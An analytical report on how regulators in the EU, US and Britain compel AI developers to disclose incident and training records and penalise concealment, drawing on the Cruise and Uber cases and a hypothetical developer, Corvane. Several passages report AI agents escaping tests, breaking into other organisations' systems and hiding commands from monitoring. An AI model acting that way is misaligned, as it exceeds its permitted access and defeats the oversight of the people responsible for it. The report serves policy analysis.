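The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Negligence is much easier to prove than the intent American judges must find before they can presume a lost electronic record was unfavorable. If Corvane's staff overlooked a folder of transcripts while preparing their answer, the Commission could fine Corvane for negligence.

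However, a truthful answer that the records no longer exist is neither incorrect nor incomplete. If Corvane admitted that its timer had erased the transcripts, the Commission would need to show that Corvane had broken another duty, such as the duty to document serious incidents under Article 55.

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any promises the provider made under the code of practice. If the provider appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

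### Why the AI Act probably has no daily fines

Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists what the Commission must consider in setting an amount, but it never gives the Commission power to impose one. EU competition law grants that power in a separate article, which the Commission relied on when it threatened Qualcomm with penalties of €580,000 a day. The phrase in Article 101 may be left over from another law or an earlier draft. A court would probably not accept it as authority for daily penalties, because EU law requires a clear legal basis for imposing them.

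The Commission can still impose a larger fine for a longer delay, but the company does not know in advance how much another week will add. Corvane's lawyers could tell its managers that each further day might cost up to $274,000 under the competition rules, whereas under the AI Act they could say only that the Commission might eventually impose a larger fine.

### Simple requests and binding requests

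In competition cases, the Commission can send a company a simple request, which the company may ignore, or a request by decision, which it must answer but can challenge in court, as Qualcomm did.

Article 91 makes no such distinction, and the provider "shall supply" whatever the Commission asks for. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding. Mondaq applies the distinction only to AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75, such as those a company builds on its own model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June 2026 that requests for information would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe.

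The Commission titled its first letters to model providers "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. A recipient familiar with competition law could reasonably have read the letters' title to mean that it did not have to reply.

Mondaq's reading fits the text better, because a letter's title cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes. A company that stayed silent could still argue that it had relied on the Commission's own description of the letter and so was neither defiant nor negligent. The Commission could avoid that argument by resending the questions in a letter that clearly required an answer.

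Whether a request is binding also affects a company's right to challenge it, because EU courts generally review acts that have legal effects. If requests under Article 91 are binding, a provider should have two months to ask the General Court to annul one. Otherwise, it would probably have to wait for a fine before going to court.

Commentators disagree about the amount as well. Lawfare gave the maximum fine for failing to comply with a request as 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such lower maximum. Lawfare's figures match a separate rule on giving misleading information to national authorities, which may explain the mistake. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $200 million by Lawfare's account and $600 million under Article 101.

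*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) cites a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin who says the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request or misleading the Commission, whatever else the company has done. This makes a request useful even when the Commission cannot yet prove a safety failure. Article 101 supports that view, since it lists failure to comply with a request separately from other breaches.

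### The first requests, in August 2026

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely, because he worked with companies in this position and 24 August was a Monday, while the 29th was a Saturday. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the AI Act on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq may have used the date of her post.

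On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that they included Chinese firms. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

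One set of letters was about how companies protected their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. The other set was about copyright and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. But Boursorama gives more than 30 as the total for both subjects.

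A regulator can easily spot a missing training summary, because the company was supposed to publish it. Security practices are harder to check, because a company can describe an impressive monitoring system without mentioning that its staff ignore the alerts. The AI Office might not discover this unless it also asked for incident records.

### Follow-up questions about escaped agents

The Commission already knew about the main incidents when it sent the first letters. OpenAI had told it about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had told it that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official who said that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

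Accounts differ on when the Commission began to ask formal questions about these incidents. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after attacks by out-of-control AI systems. Five days later, Euronews's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had sent the requests because it considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

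Virkkunen's account suggests that the first letters were more general. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said they asked about outside testing and monitoring, and that the companies had answered. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions specifically about the incidents, including how many had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

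The Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A fine for late reporting does little about incidents that a company has not noticed. To fine a company over those, the Commission would have to show that the company should have monitored its agents better, which is a different breach and usually harder to prove.

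The Commission had not publicly fined either company by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies. A company that had answered a request could be fined over that request only for what it wrote or left out.

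### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers such incidents.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it clearly does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer has put into service.

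An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

Scannell's argument is closer to the wording. Putting something into service normally means the provider chose to supply it for use, and OpenAI did not choose to let its agents attack Hugging Face. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as testing outside a laboratory to gather data, which does not fit an unplanned escape.

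The Commission has a stronger argument if the company already sells the model in Europe. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It could then base its case on the company's precautions without claiming that the escaped agent was a product.

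This argument is weaker for a model the company has never released, such as the one Senator Hawley says was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Anthropic would still be taking a risk if they refused to answer because of the exemption. Both sell general-purpose models in the EU, so Article 91 covers them as providers. The Commission also needs to know what happened before it can decide whether the exemption applies. They could answer and still argue later that the Act did not cover the incident. Corvane would have a better reason to refuse if it had never offered a model in Europe, because it would not be a provider under the Act.

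### Laws that require developers to report incidents

Regulators can only ask about an incident if they know or suspect it happened. Reporting duties are meant to solve this, but laws differ on which incidents developers must report, how soon they must report them, and what happens if they don't.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
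| California's SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
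| EU code of practice, with Article 55 of the AI Act | Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None under the code; 3% of turnover or €15 million under the Act | European Commission | Duty since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |

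Illinois's SB 315 also covers incident reporting and penalties, so a developer could have to report the same incident to three states and the EU.

Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not it has signed the voluntary EU code. The code sets specific deadlines for these reports. A company that has not signed could argue that a longer delay was reasonable, though the Commission might use the code's deadlines as a guide.

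Suppose Corvane's models were advanced enough for all three laws to apply and the New York act were already in force. If the engineer understood on 4 March that the agent had broken into another company's servers, Corvane would have until 7 March to report to New York, 9 March to the AI Office and 19 March to California. Corvane could dispute these dates if the alert showed only unusual network traffic, since it might not have known enough on 4 March for the reporting periods to begin.

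However, Corvane probably would not have to report to either state. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The agent injured nobody, and Pellworth's claimed loss is 4% of that amount. Corvane might have to report if the agent had hidden its commands from the monitoring system in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

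The EU code is more useful here because it does not require an injury for a cybersecurity breach to count as serious. New York's shorter deadline does not help if an incident falls outside the state's definition, as the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's.

California's law requires all developers of sufficiently advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law without risking this fine.

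It may also be unclear how many violations a company has committed. Corvane's agent escaped in 60 runs. The maximum fine in California would be $60 million if each run were a separate reportable incident, but $1 million if all 60 were one incident. Counting them as one seems more natural, since all the runs took place in the same test and a single report could have described them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

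The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. There appears to be no public sign that either company has refused to comply.

If either company refused, the FTC would have to ask a court to enforce its demand. Under the test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts usually enforce an agency's demand if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A developer could argue that an agent's attack on another company is not a consumer-protection matter, but would probably lose if the demand also covered what the developer had told its customers about safety.

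The FTC can also order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. It used this power in September 2025 to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. A company that has still not filed 30 days after a formal notice that its report is late owes a penalty for each further day.

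That penalty was $100 a day when Congress created it in 1914, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $698 by 2025. A company that ignored the order for a year after the penalty began would owe about $255,000. The AI Act appears to lack a daily fine like this, but the amount is so small that a large company could treat it as a fee for keeping its records private.

The FTC can obtain much larger penalties from a company that breaks an existing FTC order. Facebook agreed to an order on its privacy practices in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, to settle claims that it had violated that order. If the FTC's inquiry ends with orders that require AI companies to report incidents, concealing a later incident could cost them far more than ignoring the original demand.

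### The caps for a company with $20 billion in turnover

A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in about $38,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum penalties on that basis.

| Failure | Maximum penalty | Share of annual turnover | Time to take in that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring or misleading the European Commission, or breaking Article 55 | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
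| Failing to report an incident in California | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Failing to report an incident in New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Failing to report an incident in New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| Filing an FTC special report a year late, after the notice period | $255,000 | 0.001% | 7 minutes |
| Ignoring an FTC civil investigative demand before a court order | Nothing | 0% | None |

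The European cap is 600 times the Californian one, so California would need to prove 600 violations to reach the same amount. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Commission must keep a fine proportionate and would be unlikely to impose the maximum for one late answer. But even a fine of 1% of the maximum, or $6 million, would exceed both states' penalties for a single violation.

The European cap also rises with the company's turnover, whereas the state caps are fixed. If turnover doubled to $40 billion, the maximum European fine would rise to $1.2 billion, but the Californian penalty would still be $1 million.

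### Ofcom's fine on 4chan

A fine is useful only if the regulator can collect it. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires many websites to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. In April 2025, Ofcom asked 4chan, an American message board, for its written risk assessment and the company's worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither.

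In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information, plus £100 a day until it answered, for up to 60 days. The total could therefore not exceed £26,000. The law allowed a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, but 4chan had also withheld the revenue figure that Ofcom would need to calculate the 10%.

4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. The company and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that its demands violated their right to free speech under the US Constitution. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000, mostly for failing to check users' ages. Ofcom does not appear to have collected any of the money.

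A larger fine on 4chan would have been just as hard for Ofcom to collect. The US Supreme Court declared in *The Antelope* (1825) that no country's courts enforce another's penal laws, and American courts still generally refuse to collect foreign fines. Ofcom would therefore have to find money or property belonging to 4chan in Britain, where the company has no office. Ofcom can ask an English court to make other companies withdraw services from a website or block access to it, but that restricts the business without collecting the fine.

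Fines are easier to enforce against the leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and Dublin and paying customers across Europe. National courts in the EU can enforce a fine that the Commission imposes by decision, so the Commission could pursue money held by a company's European business. The company also has to weigh the fine against the value of continuing to sell in Europe.

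A developer with no European business might behave more like 4chan. It could publish a model's weights from abroad for anyone to download, without opening an office in the EU or charging European users. The AI Act requires most providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU who can receive the Commission's letters. But a company prepared to ignore the Commission might not appoint one, and appointing one would not guarantee that the company had money in the EU to seize.

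### OpenAI's late disclosure to Australia

An agent's developer can sometimes delay disclosure without facing any obvious fine. OpenAI told the Australian government about its model's access to Medicare statistics on 10 September 2026, 84 days after the access occurred. The company had learned of it in August, 10 to 40 days before it emailed the government.

Australian law requires some breaches to be reported, usually by the organisation that suffers them. Under privacy law, an organisation must notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach of the personal information it holds is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must also report cyberattacks on their own systems. In this case, the government agency did not know anything had happened. OpenAI knew but had no evident duty to report it, and the statistics may not have counted as personal information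 anyway.

Reading statistics without permission would not normally meet New York's or California's definition of an incident, and the EU code requires reports to the AI Office, not to a foreign government whose website an agent has entered. If these deadlines had applied, an email on 10 September would have met New York's 72-hour limit only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 7 September, and California's 15-day limit if it had learned on or after 26 August. The EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have passed.

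OpenAI disclosed the access, and it had reasons for doing so besides avoiding a fine. Australian officials might have found out later from their own logs or from a former employee, and the company would then have had to explain its silence as well as the access. But its disclosure led to difficult questions in parliament and a public apology from Kwon. Another developer might conclude that it would be better off saying nothing.

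Without a reporting duty to enforce, Australian authorities would have to prosecute the access itself. Under the federal criminal code, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data only if they intend to cause the access and know it is unauthorised. If the agent acted without instructions, prosecutors might struggle to find anyone at OpenAI who had that intent.

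## Suspension of permits and criminal liability of individuals

A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but not the loss of its permission to operate, and a prison sentence falls on the manager rather than the shareholders. American authorities have suspended the permits of a company that did not disclose part of an accident, and convicted an executive who hid a data breach.

### What Cruise told its regulators

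Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull out of traffic with the woman still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour, according to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars.

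Cruise's managers spent that night trying to correct news reports that wrongly blamed the company for the first collision. The next day, its staff briefed three regulators without mentioning the dragging, which Cruise's own software had caused.

| Regulator | What Cruise provided on 3 October | When the regulator received the full video | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | A video, which the DMV says ended when the car first stopped | 13 October | Suspension of both driverless permits |
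| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services | A phone call in which an employee said the car had stopped on impact | 19 October | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency | A video that did not play properly, then a copy of it, then a written report that omitted the dragging | 3 October | $1.5 million |

The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed the DMV. The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Staff told the firm that they had played the full 45-second recording, but a poor internet connection might have frozen or blanked out the end. The firm could not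 establish which video the DMV had seen.

Cruise acknowledged that its staff had not described the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it before the meetings. The staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer any questions. That afternoon, city officials watched the full video without interruption and asked about the second movement. The DMV's staff had not asked about it, so they probably had not seen it clearly.

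Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. However, the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. It also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

Ten months later, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, though companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial.

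NHTSA requires a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise omitted the dragging from both its first report and its ten-day report, and corrected them only on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The agency had the video all along and says it discovered the omissions by watching it. So a company can hand over a complete record and still commit an offence by describing it falsely. Corvane would run the same risk if it gave a federal agency all 60 transcripts with a report claiming that nobody had noticed the escape.

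### The suspension and the fines

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 11 days after it received the full video. Its two main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars with a human safety driver. The suspension had no end date, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), and Cruise had to satisfy the department before it could carry passengers without a driver again. Among other things, Cruise had to explain why it had not shared complete and unedited data at the start.

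When a permit is suspended immediately, delay hurts the company. A company that ignores an FTC demand loses nothing until a judge orders it to comply, whereas Cruise lost its driverless service in California immediately. Cruise could ask for a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days, but asking would not pause the suspension. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran despite the suspension.

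Cruise's managers took the threat seriously. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, phoned the DMV's director that morning to plead for another solution, a call he later described as a "Hail Mary". Another executive planned to "beg for 1 day" of further talks.

The fines were small in comparison. Cruise offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle. A judge at the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission had lacked the full details. The commission imposed that amount, the maximum, in June 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). California law let it impose this penalty instead of suspending a permit. The commission also did not have to prove that Cruise meant to mislead it, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

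Cruise then settled with NHTSA in September 2024, which required it to pay $1.5 million and report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. In November it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors would not pursue the charge if Cruise kept to the terms for three years. The three financial penalties came to $2,112,500.

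### How much the concealment contributed to Cruise's end

Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars throughout the United States. It recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software, and in December 2023 it cut 24% of its staff. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, according to Mathews (2024) in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* supports this explanation, reporting that Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* adds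 that GM expected to save over $1 billion a year by leaving the business. At that rate, GM would save more in a day than Cruise had paid in penalties. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that Waymo, a rival owned by Google's parent company, was meanwhile expanding into more cities.

An honest account on 3 October might not have saved the permits. The DMV considered the cars unsafe because one had moved with a person underneath it, and Cruise would have had to fix that fault anyway. But honesty would have removed the other reason for the suspension, which Quinn Emanuel called a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise might then have kept the managers and the officials' trust that it needed to recover.

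GM kept funding Cruise for more than 13 months after the suspension, so the suspension alone did not end the business. The concealment probably hastened the end of a company that was already losing a great deal of money. A profitable AI developer might survive a similar suspension, although it would also have more revenue to lose.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act is the closest thing to a permit suspension for general-purpose AI models. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

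Article 53 requires providers to give the AI Office their technical documentation on request and to cooperate with the Commission. A provider that refused would therefore break a duty that Article 93 covers, even though Article 93 does not expressly mention failure to disclose records. Article 93 sets no condition for withdrawing a model beyond the general test that the measure must be necessary and appropriate.

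A provider could argue that withdrawal is meant for dangerous models, not missing paperwork. EU law also requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that would work, so it would struggle to justify withdrawing a model over one late answer. The Commission would have a better case if the missing records left it unable to judge whether a model was safe, particularly if the provider had also refused access for an evaluation.

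The wording covers concealed incidents less directly, because the duty to report them is in Article 55, and the Commission's power to request compliance does not extend to that article. The Commission would have to use its general power to restrict a model, or evaluate the model first and show a serious risk.

The provider would normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acted. If the provider then kept selling the model, it could face the same maximum fine as for ignoring a request for information. The Commission has no equivalent of police impounding cars, so if a company is willing to pay the fine, Article 93 has less force than the DMV's order.

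Withdrawal also has little effect on some models. A provider can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. If a test model escapes before release, the provider has nothing on the market to withdraw.

### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have gone further than withdrawal and made companies destroy models. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app company. The agency said Everalbum had misled users about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

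In both cases the FTC objected to how the company had obtained or used personal data. Deleting the models took away what the company had gained from the data. The FTC does not appear to have ordered deletion because a company hid training or incident records, so using it for this purpose is still a proposal.

An order to delete the model could also be challenged. In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's remedies must be reasonably related to the unlawful practice. If Corvane had hidden an incident, its model would not be a product of that concealment. The connection would be closer if a developer hid its training records so that nobody could tell whether it had used the data lawfully. Everalbum and WW International agreed to their orders, so those cases do not show how a court would rule if a developer contested one.

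Deletion could also destroy evidence, because experts could no longer test the model for memorised books or recreate the conditions of an escape. A regulator would need to keep a sealed copy or forbid the company to use the model until the company produced the records. A ban would work better as pressure, because the company could regain use of the model by complying.

### Objections to suspending or withdrawing models

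The most basic obstacle to suspending permits in the United States is that developers generally need no licence to release an AI model. California's DMV could suspend Cruise's permits because state law requires them for driverless cars on public roads. Regulators have similar control over AI in some medical devices, but Corvane needs no licence to run an agent that looks for security flaws, so regulators have none to suspend. Congress or a state would first have to create a licensing system, which would burden every developer in order to control the few that conceal records.

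The federal government can exclude a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years, after a conviction or civil judgment for making false statements or destroying records. This sanction matters mainly to developers that sell to government agencies.

Suspension also hurts people who hid nothing. If the Commission withdrew a popular model, hospitals and small firms that had built services on it might have to replace it within days. A regulator can reduce the damage by restricting only the activity the missing record concerns, as the DMV did when it let Cruise keep testing with safety drivers. It could bar an AI developer from taking new customers or releasing its next model, or require the developer to turn off an agent's internet access. The developer would still have a reason to comply, and most existing users could keep using the model.

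The damage from a mistaken sanction can be impossible to undo. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, over the shredding of documents about its client Enron. The firm then gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had not properly told jurors that they could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had almost no business left, and thousands of employees who had nothing to do with Enron had lost their jobs. A temporary restriction with a quick hearing is safer than permanent removal from the market.

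### American crimes of concealment

Prosecutors can instead charge the people who hid or destroyed the record. Several federal offences could apply.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | A deliberate lie about something important in a federal matter, or a scheme to conceal it | 5 years |
| Obstructing a proceeding, § 1505 | Corruptly obstructing a pending federal agency proceeding or an inquiry by Congress | 5 years |
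| Falsifying or destroying records, § 1519 | Altering, hiding, falsifying or destroying a record to impede a federal agency's investigation, including one the person expects | 20 years |
| Tampering with evidence, § 1512(c) | Corruptly hiding or destroying a record to keep it out of an official proceeding, such as a federal lawsuit | 20 years |
| Misprision of felony, § 4 | Knowing of a felony, not reporting it and taking active steps to conceal it | 3 years |

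Suppose Corvane's engineer wiped his test folder because he expected the FTC to ask for the transcripts. He could face up to 20 years in prison for destroying records. If he wiped it to defeat Pellworth's lawsuit, prosecutors could charge him with tampering with evidence. An officer who knew about the folder but swore to the court that no copy existed would risk a perjury charge. Unlike criminal contempt, these offences do not depend on a court order. But nobody would be guilty if a timer had erased the transcripts because staff forgot to turn it off.

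Staying silent is usually not a crime either. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit overturned a federal official's convictions for concealing facts from investigators because he had no clear legal duty to disclose them. This is another reason for a federal reporting duty, which would allow prosecutors to argue that an executive who knowingly hid a reportable incident had concealed information the company was legally required to disclose.

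The false-statement law also covers investigations by congressional committees. Anyone who deliberately lies in reply to a letter like Senator Hawley's could be committing a crime if the committee has authorised the investigation.

### The conviction of Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer while the FTC was investigating the company's 2014 data breach. He testified to the agency under oath on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him about a new breach, in which they had taken records on about 57 million users and drivers, including around 600,000 driving-licence numbers.

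Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had not taken any data. Sullivan did not tell the FTC about the breach, which became public in November 2017 after Uber's new chief executive learned of it.

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, for concealing the hackers' felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The judge warned that future defendants should expect prison.

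The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025. Sullivan had argued that the agreements with the hackers authorised their access to Uber's data, so he had no felony to conceal. The court held that a company could not authorise a break-in after it had happened.

Both convictions would be harder to obtain against Corvane's staff. The FTC was not investigating the company in March, so its staff had no pending proceeding to obstruct. Misprision requires a felony, and an agent that breaks into a server without anyone's instructions may not have committed one, because it is not a person. The FTC is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so an employee of either company who deliberately hid a relevant incident from it could face much the same obstruction charge as Sullivan.

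### Naming the responsible manager in advance

Britain's Online Safety Act makes it a crime to ignore an information notice from Ofcom or to destroy the information it requires. It is also a crime to give Ofcom false information knowingly or recklessly, or to encrypt information so that Ofcom cannot understand it. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer. If the company then commits an offence, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it is also guilty. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

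The act covers search engines and services on which users share content, including some chatbots, but it would not cover Corvane's security agent. Ofcom would also struggle to bring a manager in California before a British court. It chose to fine 4chan when the site did not answer. The EU's AI Act has no comparable offence for managers, since its fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider.

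Critics of personal liability worry that companies will blame a subordinate to protect their leaders. Sullivan had told Uber's then chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the breach, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting that its staff had concealed the breach and cooperating in the case against Sullivan. Prosecutors did charge Cruise, but they gave it credit because the employees it held responsible had left. A developer could likewise dismiss the engineer who ignored an alert, even if senior managers had decided to say nothing about it.

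Fear of prosecution may make engineers less willing to write down what went wrong. Lawmakers can limit this by punishing deliberate or reckless concealment rather than honest mistakes, and by protecting staff who report an incident internally.

The British rule makes scapegoating harder because a company has to identify someone with real authority before it answers regulators. When Cruise's permits were suspended, its chief executive, chief legal officer and chief operating officer were still trying to find out what their staff had told regulators three weeks earlier. Under a rule like Britain's, one of them might have had to check the answers before Cruise gave them.

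## Penalty size, chance of detection and side effects

A manager who has to check Corvane's answer to the court can still leave out the 60 transcripts. Her decision will depend on the penalty and on how likely she thinks it is that anyone will find out, so a large maximum fine will do little to deter her if she expects never to pay it.

### When withholding a record pays

Withholding pays when the company's gain exceeds the chance of discovery multiplied by what it loses on discovery:

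G > p × S

G is how much more the company expects to pay if it discloses the record than if it doesn't. Suppose Corvane's lawyers think Pellworth has a 90% chance of winning its $40 million with the transcripts and a 30% chance without them. Corvane would then expect to pay $36 million if it discloses the transcripts and $12 million if it doesn't, so G is $24 million.

The chance that someone discovers the concealment and proves it is p. S is everything Corvane then loses. It loses the $24 million gain, because the court now has the transcripts, and it also pays a penalty, F. So S = G + F, and the smallest penalty that makes withholding unprofitable is:

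F = G × (1 − p) / p

If the chance of discovery is 50%, a penalty of $24 million is enough. At 10% the penalty has to be $216 million, and at 5% it has to be $456 million, almost a quarter of Corvane's annual turnover.

A leading developer can gain far more from concealment. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, the Los Angeles Times reports. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could avoid a similar settlement by hiding where its books came from. If it was caught, it would have to pay the settlement plus a fine of up to $600 million, the European maximum for a company of that size. Concealment would still be profitable on average unless the chance of discovery was above 71%.

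Disclosing internal messages can also be expensive. In September 2026 the news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft made public several messages they had obtained in discovery. In one, the head of ChatGPT called the companies' products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. The publishers say such statements "eviscerate" the fair use defence, which depends partly on whether the products compete with journalism. Microsoft says the quoted remarks from its chief executive are consistent with its position in the case. Nobody knows yet how much the messages will cost OpenAI, but the company surely had a reason to keep them private.

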